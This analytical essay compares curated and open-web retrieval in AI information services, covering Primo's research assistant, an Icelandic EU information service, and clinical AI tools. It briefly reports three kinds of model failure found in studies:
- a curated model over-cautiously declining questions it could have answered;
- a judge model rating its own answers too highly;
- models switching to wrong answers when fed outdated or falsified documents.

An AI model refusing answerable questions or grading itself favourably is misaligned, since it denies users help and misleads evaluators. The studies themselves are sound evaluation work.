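CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, notes from a consortium of Illinois libraries, says that the tool's limits were unclear to users and that a default label, "the 5 most relevant sources", could mislead them. The tool also left out each library's local collections and material from suppliers outside the index, such as EBSCO, unless another supplier had provided a matching record. Most of the 26 people who answered a survey after CARLI's webinar thought the tool was not ready. The "View More Results" link repeats the search in ordinary Primo, which includes JSTOR and the other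 excluded suppliers, but a student satisfied with the overview has little reason to click it.

The assistant also offered students sources they could not open, because it searched nearly the whole index, whether or not their library subscribed. In SHERIF's *Clarivate December 2024* (2024), a set of answers to British libraries, the company said it had no plans to limit results to available texts but was open to feedback. It had added the option by June 2025. The promise of content "vetted by libraries" was therefore overstated, since much of what the tool searched had not been chosen by librarians at the student's own university.

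### Why publishers hold back abstracts

Tay thinks Ex Libris made some of the exclusions for technical reasons, but that most of the named suppliers chose to stay out. JSTOR may not have had the rights. He considers opting out a mistake. Some publishers once refused to appear in Google Scholar and the first discovery services, then agreed to be included after they saw their competitors gain readers.

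Publishers worry that students will read the AI overview and never open the article, which matters because libraries count how often people use a journal when deciding what to cancel. Tay replies that this would require an oddly lazy student, one who settles for a summary when there is one but would otherwise click through to the full text. That student does not seem so odd, since someone who needs a single finding for an essay will open the paper if nothing else supplies it. Tay's stronger point is that the assistant uses only abstracts and that libraries have often already paid for the articles.

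Publishers have also withdrawn abstracts from open indexes, which many newer AI search tools depend on. One such index is OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) describes as a common source for these tools. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, found that OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's subscription articles in November 2022 and seems to have removed Elsevier's in November 2024. Library Learning Space (2025), summarising an article by Tay, reports that abstract coverage fell from around 80% to below 40%, and to 22.5% for Elsevier articles from 2022 to 2024.

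This does not affect Primo and Summon directly, because they have their own index. In tools that rely on open data, articles anyone can read for free keep their abstracts while many subscription articles lose them, so the tools find the free articles more easily, whatever their merits. Tay notes in *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (Tay and Kramer, 2024) that two AI research tools, Elicit and Undermind, tell users when they cannot display an abstract because its owner has asked them not to. Primo's assistant would be better with a similar notice about JSTOR.

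### Retracted papers

Journals retract a paper when they find serious errors or misconduct in it, but the text usually stays online with a warning. An AI tool that reads the text but misses the warning will present the paper's findings as sound.

In June 2025 Tay tested how eight tools, including Elicit, SciSpace and Primo's assistant, handled a well-known retracted paper from 2020 about mentors and the later success of young scientists. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay explains that he turned the retracted paper's title into a question, the kind of wording most likely to bring up the study itself. The test is deliberately hard, but a student who has heard of a surprising result may well ask about it in similar words. Tay then repeated the test with a little-known retracted paper and considered what happens when users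 upload such a paper themselves, which bypasses any rule about the index.

A medical library in New York ran a similar check. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a retracted article that carries prominent warnings on its publisher's site and in PubMed, the main index of medical research, but had no warning in SciSpace.

Ex Libris excludes retracted papers, which is sensible for a tool that summarizes five abstracts in one paragraph. But this works only if someone has marked the record as retracted, and articles that relied on the retracted paper stay in. Ex Libris also excludes retraction notices, so a student who asks about a discredited study will not learn from the assistant that the journal withdrew it, and may get an overview based on papers that cite it approvingly.

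A library can label retracted papers instead of excluding them. The University of Stirling's *New* announces that the university's library search, which already flagged retracted articles, now also flags articles that cite them. An AI assistant should probably not use retracted papers as evidence but should still have access to the retraction notices, so that a question about such a paper brings up its retraction.

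### Who decided what a student could find

To find out why a student's search for "Tulsa race massacre" had failed, a librarian had to consider decisions by several organisations, most of which had no contract with the library for the AI tool.

| Who | What they decided | What the library could see | What the library could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers and journals | Whether the assistant could use their records; which papers to retract | The names of excluded suppliers | Complain as a customer |
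| Ex Libris and Clarivate | The scope of the index, the ranking, the instructions to the model and the filter settings | The scope and the main steps, but not the filter settings | Ask for changes |
| Microsoft | The filter's categories, grades and default settings | Nothing specific until outsiders identified Azure | Ask Clarivate to adjust the settings |
| OpenAI | The model's training | The model's name, and the keyword phrases it wrote if a search ran | Nothing |
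| The library | Whether to offer the assistant, and some labels and links | Everything | Change its own decision |

The student's wording mattered too, as the searches about Gaza show.

The library could not overrule anyone else's decisions about the assistant. Its only sure option was to leave the assistant off, and at first even that did not block all access. Tay noted at the launch that librarians could hide the link to Primo's assistant, but anyone who knew the address could still sign in and use it. Some other products give libraries less choice. According to a University of Lethbridge guide, the library controls the AI features in JSTOR and EBSCO, but the vendor controls those in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and in SciFinder, a chemistry database.

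This loss of control began before AI. A cataloguing librarian in The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) argues that discovery services moved "intellectual control" from libraries to companies by loading millions of records from suppliers into the library's own search. The complaint is fair, though few libraries could catalogue that many articles themselves. With an ordinary discovery service, a librarian can repeat a student's search and look through the results, which wasn't possible when the AI filter stopped a search, because it returned none.

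Clarivate loosened the filter after months of collective complaints from libraries and public criticism, and it has invited librarians to join a working group on the subject. In its account, Clarivate names two subjects it unblocked and one kind of request it still blocks, but it does not give the new settings or a list of affected searches. A librarian helping a student with an error message still has to guess whether the question was too short or the subject was blocked.

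## A public information service tested with vetted sources and with open web search

Limiting an AI assistant to vetted documents should make its sources more reliable but leave more questions unanswered. In 2026, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues at the University of Iceland measured both effects by having one AI service answer the same questions twice, once from a vetted archive and once from the open web (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*).

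### The archive, the questions and the reviewers

The service, Evrópuvefur, is a university website that answers the public's questions about the European Union (EU). The Icelandic state funds it but does not control what it publishes. Between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's earlier bid to join the EU, 87 contributors wrote 742 answers, which editors approved. The membership talks then stopped, and the site was largely inactive until the university revived it for the 29 August 2026 referendum on whether to resume them. Voters said no by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026).

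The curated collection consisted of about 670 of the old answers. For each question, an embedding model found the closest articles, and one of Google's Gemini models wrote an answer from them, with instructions to say so if they did not contain enough information. On the web path, Gemini ran its own searches and chose which pages to use. It had instructions to prefer a long list of trusted sites and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

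The service had no users yet, so the researchers had Gemini write 287 questions based on material from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking site that follows the referendum debate. They were right to take the questions from outside the archive, because questions based on the archive would have hidden its gaps. But the set leans towards the arguments of 2026, so people who only want to know what the European Commission does would probably find an answer in the archive more often than these questions suggest.

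The reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs, paid about €10 per answer. They judged each answer by seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it answered the question, was factually accurate and could be published with minor edits. Separately, they flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They reviewed 262 curated answers and 187 web answers, some more than once, which produced 551 evaluations.

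### What each path answered

| | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Average score on the other six criteria | 4.33 | 4.70 |
| The same score, counting only evaluations where the question was answered | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Accurate, when the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, when the question was answered | 87% | 72% |
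| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

Reviewers rated both versions for 179 of the questions. Only the web path answered 82 of these, and only the archive path answered 8.

The two paths failed in different ways. Of the curated answers that did not answer the question, 87% contained an abstention, a stock sentence saying that Evrópuvefur's material was insufficient. That sentence appeared in 70% of all curated answers, so roughly a quarter of them must have included it and still satisfied the reviewer, presumably by answering part of the question. The web path almost never abstained. Among its few failures, one answer consisted of the model's own search notes, and several others answered a slightly different question. This was usually because the original question rested on a false or outdated premise, such as that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution.

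When the archive path did answer, its answers were more often publishable than the web path's. The four-point difference in accuracy is too small to mean much.

The 35% in the last row is the study's best-known figure. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, and 87 of their 110 flags were for untrustworthiness rather than irrelevance. However, an answer counts towards the 35% even if only one of its sources was flagged. The average web answer cited nearly six sources, and reviewers flagged only about one citation in ten. The archive's 6% is not a fair comparison, because editors had already vetted its articles and reviewers could flag them only as outdated, not as untrustworthy.

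### Is the archive or the model to blame?

Einarsson and colleagues argue that the curated path scored low because of gaps in the archive, not because of the model's competence. They recommend widening the collection and keeping it up to date, without letting the model answer more freely. The model's abstentions and the good quality of the answers it did give support this.

But an abstention shows only that the model did not find enough in the passages it received. The archive may have lacked the information, the search may have missed the right article, or the model may have been too cautious with a usable one. The wrong abstentions in the test by Zhang and colleagues show that over-caution is a real possibility. Nobody reports checking the declined questions against the 670 articles by hand.

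The archive's age also explains the results by type of question less well than one would expect. The curated path left 55% of the questions about history unanswered, but only 31% of those about the referendum, which took place 13 years after the archive's last article. The 31% figure is based on just 12 questions and may be a fluke. The 55% figure is harder to dismiss, because an archive from 2013 should do relatively well on history. Either the archive never covered those subjects, or the search failed to find the relevant articles.

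Comparing only the answered questions doesn't show which path is better either, because each path answered a different set. The archive path may look good partly because it answered the easier ones.

A librarian could find out in a few days by looking in the archive for answers to 50 declined questions. If most of the answers were there, the service would need a better search, which is much cheaper than commissioning hundreds of new articles. Limited coverage is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap, because 670 articles are not many for a subject as large as the EU.

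### Why the trusted list did so little

The list of trusted sites did not keep weak sources out, so the researchers measured its effect by running all 287 questions through the web path twice more, once with the list and once without. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it. The model can still cite sites outside the list because the list is only an instruction, whereas an archive limits what the search can return.

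The list was also oddly curated. It included the European Movement Ireland, which promotes Ireland's ties with the EU, under "reputable news outlets", but left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The web path never cited RÚV in its 287 answers for the main study, which the researchers call striking. In the follow-up test, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, so the list was not the reason for RÚV's absence from the main study.

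The follow-up used the same model, search tool and questions, but ran at a different time and asked for citations in a different format. Those small changes were apparently enough to bring a national broadcaster into the answers, so an operator can't assume that the results of a single test will hold after the next adjustment. The Colombian news site La Silla Vacía, whose chatbot draws on the site's own archive, checks for such shifts with a spreadsheet of questions and expected answers. Its staff rerun the questions whenever they change the instructions, the model or a setting, according to GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive* (2026).

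### A flagged source and a harmful answer

A flag means that one reviewer considered a source unfit to cite. An answer causes harm only if it is wrong or misleading and someone believes it and is worse off as a result. The study did not give the answers to any readers, so it could not measure harm.

The reviewers' comments show that they sometimes flagged sources for reasons other than accuracy. One reviewer flagged an unfamiliar news site while noting that all its information seemed correct. Others flagged pages because of a paywall or a broken link, or because they would have preferred the original report to a news story about it. One reviewer flagged an article cited for facts but accepted it in another answer as evidence of what people were arguing. Of the web answers with a flagged source, 84% were free of made-up content, compared with 92% of the other web answers. In a sample of this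 size, that difference could be due to chance or it could be real.

An answer can also cite six respectable sources and still misreport them or present only one side. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that flagging individual sources cannot reveal one-sidedness, and they propose a separate criterion for balance.

Flags also depend on the reviewer. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on just six of them. The researchers concede that people who study the EU might be seen as favouring it, and say they asked the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards, not by their politics. The outlet with the most flags was Útvarp Saga, a radio station that openly opposes EU membership, but a reviewer also flagged an article from the pro-EU European Movement for not being neutral. Útvarp Saga is a reasonable source for what opponents of membership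 believe, though a poor one for the size of a fishing quota. A service that blocked it would lose an outlet on the side that won the referendum.

### How many good answers one bad answer cancels

Whether the archive or the web is better depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. Let g be the share of all questions that a path answers well and b the share it answers badly, and let L be the number of good answers that one bad answer cancels. An abstention counts as zero. Each path then scores g − L × b, and the curated path scores higher when

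L > (g_open − g_curated) / (b_open − b_curated)

This works as long as the open path gives more bad answers than the curated one. The study's percentages are enough for a rough calculation. For example, reviewers said that 48.5% of the curated answers answered the question and that 89% of those were accurate, so g_curated is about 43%. The result depends heavily on what counts as a good answer:

| A good answer is one that is | Archive: good | Archive: bad | Web: good | Web: bad | Archive is better if L exceeds |
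|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable with minor edits | 42% | 6% | 66% | 26% | about 1.2 |
| Factually accurate | 43% | 5% | 78% | 14% | about 4 |

By the first standard, the archive is the better choice if a bad answer does even slightly more harm than a good answer does good. But an answer could fail that standard because of a weak source or clumsy writing, and neither does enough harm to offset a good answer. When two reviewers applied the standard to the same answer, they also disagreed more than a third of the time. Accuracy is closer to what matters to a reader. Judged by accuracy, the archive's gaps are worth accepting only if one wrong answer does more harm than four right answers do good.

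That trade-off may be reasonable for a university advising voters before a referendum. A false statement about what the vote would decide can spread under the university's name, and there may be no time to correct it. The trade-off seems unjustified for a question about how the EU sets its budget.

The calculation also assumes that an abstention does no harm, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, someone who gets no answer may instead ask a general chatbot, which will answer from the open web without the university's instructions or reviewers. Second, reviewers also marked nearly half of the curated non-answers as factually inaccurate. Einarsson and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the rating form, on which a non-answer automatically fails several criteria. If the marks recorded real errors, however, the archive path would have given more inaccurate answers than the web path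 (29% against 19%) and fewer good ones, and no value of L would favour it.

A service could search the archive first and go to the web only when the archive falls short, labelling each answer as coming from one or the other. If web search did as well on the leftover questions as it did in general, 100 questions would produce about 83 accurate answers and 12 inaccurate ones, which is more accurate answers and fewer inaccurate ones than the web alone would give. The archive alone would still be preferable if one wrong answer outweighed more than five or six right ones.

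Einarsson and colleagues also suggest adding Evrópuvefur's own articles to the web path's trusted list. They had left the site off to keep the comparison clean, but reviewers sometimes noticed that the web path cited a weak page when a better Evrópuvefur article existed. Because the list changed the model's choices so little, a fixed rule to search the archive first would probably work better.

### When vetted documents go out of date

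The archive's articles passed editorial review at least 13 years before the test, and they predate Britain's vote to leave the EU. Reviewers flagged them 18 times, always for outdated content. The number of outdated articles may well be higher, since reviewers looked only at those the model cited. Vetting establishes that a document was sound when it was checked, and an AI system that treats the whole collection as reliable cannot detect which articles have since become outdated.

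Staff at Carnegie Mellon University's library in Pittsburgh built a chatbot called ScottAI and launched it in July 2025. The first version drew mainly on the library's web pages and its answers to common questions. In February 2026 a user asked whether the library offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI wrongly said yes, based on a news article the library had published in 2019, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. The error probably wasted a few minutes, but it came from the library's own website, which any curator would have approved as a source.

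CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes how the builders connected ScottAI directly to the library's catalogue, its list of databases and several other systems, so that it can look up current holdings instead of relying on old pages. Librarians wrote instructions on what each source contains and when the chatbot should ask a follow-up question. They also try to make it fail with questions from their own subjects, and the lead developer, Haoyong Lan, traces each weak answer to its cause. Some of these tests exposed outdated web pages, which staff corrected. Users logged only 1,414 sessions in the first year, about four a day, so a small staff can work this way, but a national service could not read every conversation.

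Live connections help with facts that a database keeps current, such as whether the library has a subscription, but not with explanations and news, which nobody updates after publication. ChatEurope, an EU-funded chatbot that answers from the reporting of its partner news organisations, had this problem when it launched in 2025. The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers* reports that the chatbot gave old election results for Germany. When asked about threats to Europe, it pointed to air pollution, cited sources from 2018 and did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The journalist asked just a few questions, but Deutsche Welle, one of the partners, largely accepted the criticism. DW's *ChatEurope* says the tool "under-delivered at first" but has improved a lot since.

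ChatEurope's partners publish news every day, so a shortage of recent articles is unlikely to have been the cause. The search step is a more likely cause, because a passage about dangers to Europe matches the question equally well whether it dates from 2018 or last week.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether a model that already knows the current answer would ignore an old document. They used 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, drawn from medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn a 40-year-old doctrine on how far judges should defer to federal agencies. They first asked each question without documents. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a text based on the old guidance.

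A single outdated text often changed the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time when the researchers only supplied the text and 66% of the time when they told it to follow the text. For a Qwen model, the figures were 37% and 75%. Curated services give their models much the same instruction, which helps protect users from invented answers but also exposes them to outdated errors in the collection. The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because a real search might return a newer document alongside the old one.

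In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured the damage on a larger scale by corrupting a collection. They wrote a short reference article for each of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, then had a language model produce altered versions. In one kind, a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in the same confident tone, to imitate outdated or mistyped information. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of a sample of the questions correctly with no documents, 98.6% with the clean articles and 27% with articles falsified this way. Each question had four options, so 27% is barely better than guessing. The gain from clean articles is larger than any real collection would give, because each article stated the answer outright. Altered figures that left the right answer in place, and filler that contained no answer, did less damage, as expected, since the model could fall back on what it had learned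 in training.

Putting a date on every document, the obvious remedy, did little on its own in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. In 50 of their cases, they gave models the same old text twice, dating the question once before the guidance changed and once after. The models mostly gave the same answer both times, because they could not work out from the publication date when the guidance had stopped applying. When the prompt also stated that end date, the largest Qwen model correctly changed its answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

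Ranking newer documents higher reduced wrong switches by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. That might help ChatEurope, but it wouldn't help with Evrópuvefur's archive, because all the articles there are old.

Somebody therefore has to reread the documents and record which ones no longer apply, as librarians do when they weed superseded books from their shelves. An editor who knows the subject can do this for 670 articles in a few weeks. The editor can mark an old article as historical instead of deleting it, so that the service can still explain what Iceland negotiated in 2012. GOV.UK Chat's collection has about 100,000 pages, and one editor would need years to read it once.

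## Clinical reference tools compared with general-purpose models

Medical publishers have long paid people to do this kind of rereading. UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals buy for their doctors, employs physicians to write articles on thousands of conditions and revise them as new studies appear. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, now sells UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot that answers from those articles. A newer rival, OpenEvidence, searches medical journals and guidelines and gives doctors a summary with references. The company estimates that 40% of American physicians use it.

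### Who chooses the medical literature

UpToDate's authors and editors decide which studies matter and what doctors should conclude from them, so its chatbot works from their judgements. OpenEvidence works more directly from journal articles, which have already passed peer review, and its software picks the articles for each question. It has agreements with the publishers of some leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, so publishers influence what it can use, as they do with Primo's assistant.

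Peer-reviewed articles vary a great deal in quality. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes a feature that rates the literature behind an answer using GRADE, a widely used method for judging how far medical evidence can be trusted. A low grade is a useful warning, but the rating covers only the studies the tool found, so a doctor cannot use it to learn whether the search missed a better one.

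Outsiders know little about how either tool works. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, say the tools' results are hard to explain without knowing their architecture. Researchers who tested OpenEvidence in June 2026 could identify the version only by date. Doctors see only the references in each answer, which aren't enough for an audit like the one in the rent-cap example.

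### The NYU study

Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested the two clinical tools and three general-purpose models on 1,000 tasks. Half were multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The rest came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians.

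| | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The differences on the exam are small, and neither clinical tool scored significantly below Claude. The gap on HealthBench is much larger, but OpenAI wrote the test, one OpenAI model graded the answers and another got the top score. The clinical tools also did significantly worse on HealthBench questions about sending people to emergency care and fitting an answer to the reader's expertise. Those skills matter less in a tool doctors use to look up evidence.

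These results come from a December 2025 preprint. The final study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, with newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a panel of three AI graders. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians after comments from peer reviewers. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

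The general models beat both clinical tools on all three tests. On the physicians' questions, OpenEvidence only tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, argued that the general models had been trained on the public tests' questions and answers, while his company had chosen not to train on them. Such training may well have inflated the general models' scores, a risk the preprint acknowledges. But it does not explain the result on the 100 physicians' questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence has also sometimes treated such exams as meaningful. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that in September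 the company announced a score of 100% on MedQA.

The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its software to help build a competing product and had produced the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. The preprint lists consulting work by Oermann for Google, which made one of the winning models. UpToDate raised a better objection, that the researchers published sample questions but not all 100, so nobody else can repeat the test or check how they chose the questions.

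### A second study, with questions from OpenEvidence

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, and that they published a preprint within two weeks. The preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used a set of 620 questions, called Real-POCQi, that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. The competing models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. For questions from their own specialties, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each answer.

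The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons that a system wins minus the percentage that it loses. Ties count for neither side. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. Its average lead over its three rivals was 25 points on accuracy, 30 on usefulness in patient care and 39 on the quality of its sources. Claude and Gemini had win differences close to zero on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was last on every criterion.

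OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and the team released the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can recheck the statistics.

The company's role in recruiting the judges is more concerning. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and account holders favoured it more strongly, by 34 points on accuracy compared with 23 among the others. Physicians without accounts still preferred it, so familiarity does not explain the whole result.

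The ratings record physicians' impressions, which may be wrong. Physicians spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, long enough to notice a familiar mistake but not to look up a disputed claim. Two-thirds of them saw the answers without citations but still rated OpenEvidence's sources far above the others', presumably based on the guidelines and trials that the answers mentioned. Brevity may have lowered GPT-5.5's ratings, since its answer was the shorter of the two 83% of the time. When its answer was longer, its accuracy ratings were about the same as its rivals'. OpenEvidence was rated higher even when its answer was shorter.

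### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the physicians' questions came from users of the kind of system that won. The NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT, while the other doctors had asked OpenEvidence. People may bring different problems to each system, and OpenEvidence has had years to adapt to its users. Oermann also says that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence.

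The source of the questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence again came out ahead, by 14 points on accuracy, although it had trailed far behind on HealthBench in the NYU preprint. AI grading cannot fully explain them either, because the human judges at NYU also preferred the general models.

However, the physicians in the two studies judged answers differently. The NYU physicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale with fixed criteria, and there is no sign that the researchers matched them to questions in their own fields. Feng's physicians were specialists who chose between two answers. Fixed criteria reward an answer for covering the expected points, while a specialist choosing between two answers can pick whichever seems more useful. OpenEvidence may also have improved, since the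 preprint used its answers from September 2025, nine months before the second study.

AI graders add their own bias. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 rated its own answers too highly, and its overall rankings tended to run opposite to the physicians'. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this problem using answers from eight models to the same 620 questions.

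### Harmful advice and missing advice

The answer doctors prefer is not necessarily the safest. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested for harm directly in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised July 2026). Their NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, and 1,000 variants in which they changed details that should not affect the advice.

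For each case, the researchers collected a long list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A system made an error if it recommended an action rated 3 or lower, or left out one rated 7 or higher. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians' ratings fell in that range. An AI grader compared the systems' answers with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

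The four clinical tools tested (OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The trade-off formula for the Icelandic service counted an unanswered question as harmless, which would clearly be wrong in these cases.

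More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor may notice a wrong dose, but nothing in an answer draws attention to a test it omits. The figure probably overstates the danger somewhat. The grader often penalised systems for steps they had implied but not stated, and many of the missing items were patient advice or follow-up arrangements, which a doctor might well supply without prompting.

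In another part of the study, 101 general physicians worked on some of the cases with and without AI. They did better with AI but often ignored its good recommendations, so a patient can miss out on complete advice even when a tool gives it. None of the three studies tracked patient outcomes.

The differences among the four clinical tools were too small to be statistically significant, but three of the companies claimed a victory:

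- **Doximity** came first for safety, according to its head of medical AI, Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*.
- **AMBOSS** came first for accuracy and completeness, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026).
- **OpenEvidence** was the tool that physicians picked most often when they could use any they liked, a finding that OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release.

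OpenEvidence also disputed Doximity's score. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes Nadler's complaint that a rigorous study would not let companies ask for "re-tests". The researchers had published sample cases before the final round of testing, so it is reasonable to worry that companies trained their systems on them. To check for this, the researchers trained two models on the published cases. Both did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the secret ones, a pattern that no tested system showed.

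Newer comparisons have not settled the matter. In October 2026, Doximity released research in which its own dose checker outperformed general models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence, particularly in a market this hostile. Earlier that month, Doximity and OpenEvidence settled lawsuits that included claims of corporate espionage (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

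### Why the results do not show what the collection contributes

NOHARM is the best evidence so far that clinical tools give safer advice than general models. The medical literature behind the tools may not explain the difference, because the companies that make them also choose the language model, write its instructions and decide how many times the system checks a draft.

Some of NOHARM's results suggest that these other choices matter. A prompt that encouraged complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already tuned the instructions. The general models also improved when models from different companies reviewed one another's work, without any added medical collection. NOHARM did not score citations, so it cannot show whether the tools made good use of their literature. It also did not include UpToDate, whose editors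 do the most selecting.

To measure the effect of a collection, researchers would need to run the same model with the same instructions, once with the collection and once without it. They could add a third run with access to the open web. In the Icelandic test, Gemini models wrote the answers on both paths, so the models at least came from the same company. In the three medical studies, the researchers could not turn off the commercial tools' document collections or replace the model.

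### A small model with 87 guidelines

MAM-AI, a prototype for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, allowed that kind of test. Internet connections there are unreliable, so the whole system runs on an Android device. The developers chose its 87 documents from international and British guidelines, handbooks for clinics with few resources, and national standards from Tanzania and Zanzibar (Ren, 2026, *MAM-AI*). Unlike the companies, they publish the source of every document. For each question, the search step gives three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model small enough to run on a tablet.

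Ren first measured coverage with 312 questions written by nurses in Kenya. Seven search methods each retrieved 20 passages per question, and an AI judge graded them. For 96.5% of the questions, at least one passage had some relevant content, and for 89.4% at least one was specific enough to meet a stricter standard. About 11 questions therefore had no relevant material in the collection, and another 22 had only partly helpful material. These figures reflect a very thorough search, but the app passes along only three passages, whose average relevance on these questions was 2.13 out of 6.

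The app's answer can depend heavily on those three passages. When asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a section on treatment and named suitable drugs and tests. When asked about the same patient with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, it found a definition from the same source and an exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. This time its answer was only that the woman would receive an anti-nausea drug, which it didn't name, although the collection still contained the section on treatment.

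A small model that relies closely on the passages it is given answers specifically when they are good, and vaguely when they are related to the question but don't quite answer it. Across the Kenyan questions as a whole, the passages did not help. The table shows what share of the facts in experts' reference answers each model stated, and what share of its answers an AI judge considered potentially harmful or dangerous. The instructions were the same throughout.

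| Model | Passages from the collection? | Key facts stated | Potentially harmful or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | No | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yes | 28% | 16% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Yes | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 42% | 13% |

The first two rows compare the same model with and without the documents. With them, its answers included slightly fewer key facts and were harmful about as often. The differences are much larger in the last three rows, which compare different models using the same collection and search. Gemma 3n gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the similarly sized Gemma 4. The judge rated 11 of Gemma 3n's answers outright dangerous and only one of Gemma 4's, which a second check found to be standard first aid for choking. One of Gemma 3n's dangerous answers recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. If changing the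 model can make this much difference with a fixed collection, a comparison between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 can't show what OpenEvidence's literature contributes.

OpenEvidence's collection may still be useful, since it is far larger and is searched differently. Ren's scores also don't measure whether a nurse can check an answer against the guideline, which may be the main benefit of the documents. AI judges did most of the scoring. The planned field test did not take place, so nobody knows how the app performs in a clinic.

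Changing the instructions also changed Gemma 4's answers. With its original instructions, the model told the nurse to see a doctor in about a third of its answers, which doesn't help where no doctor is available. New instructions to give first-line treatment before advising referral cut that share to 3%, but the share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

Ideally, the app would use the collection only when it helps, which requires a way to predict when it will. The archive-first service proposed for Iceland would need something similar. In an experiment with Gemma 3n, Ren tried using the similarity between the question and the passages, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the passages would improve an answer.

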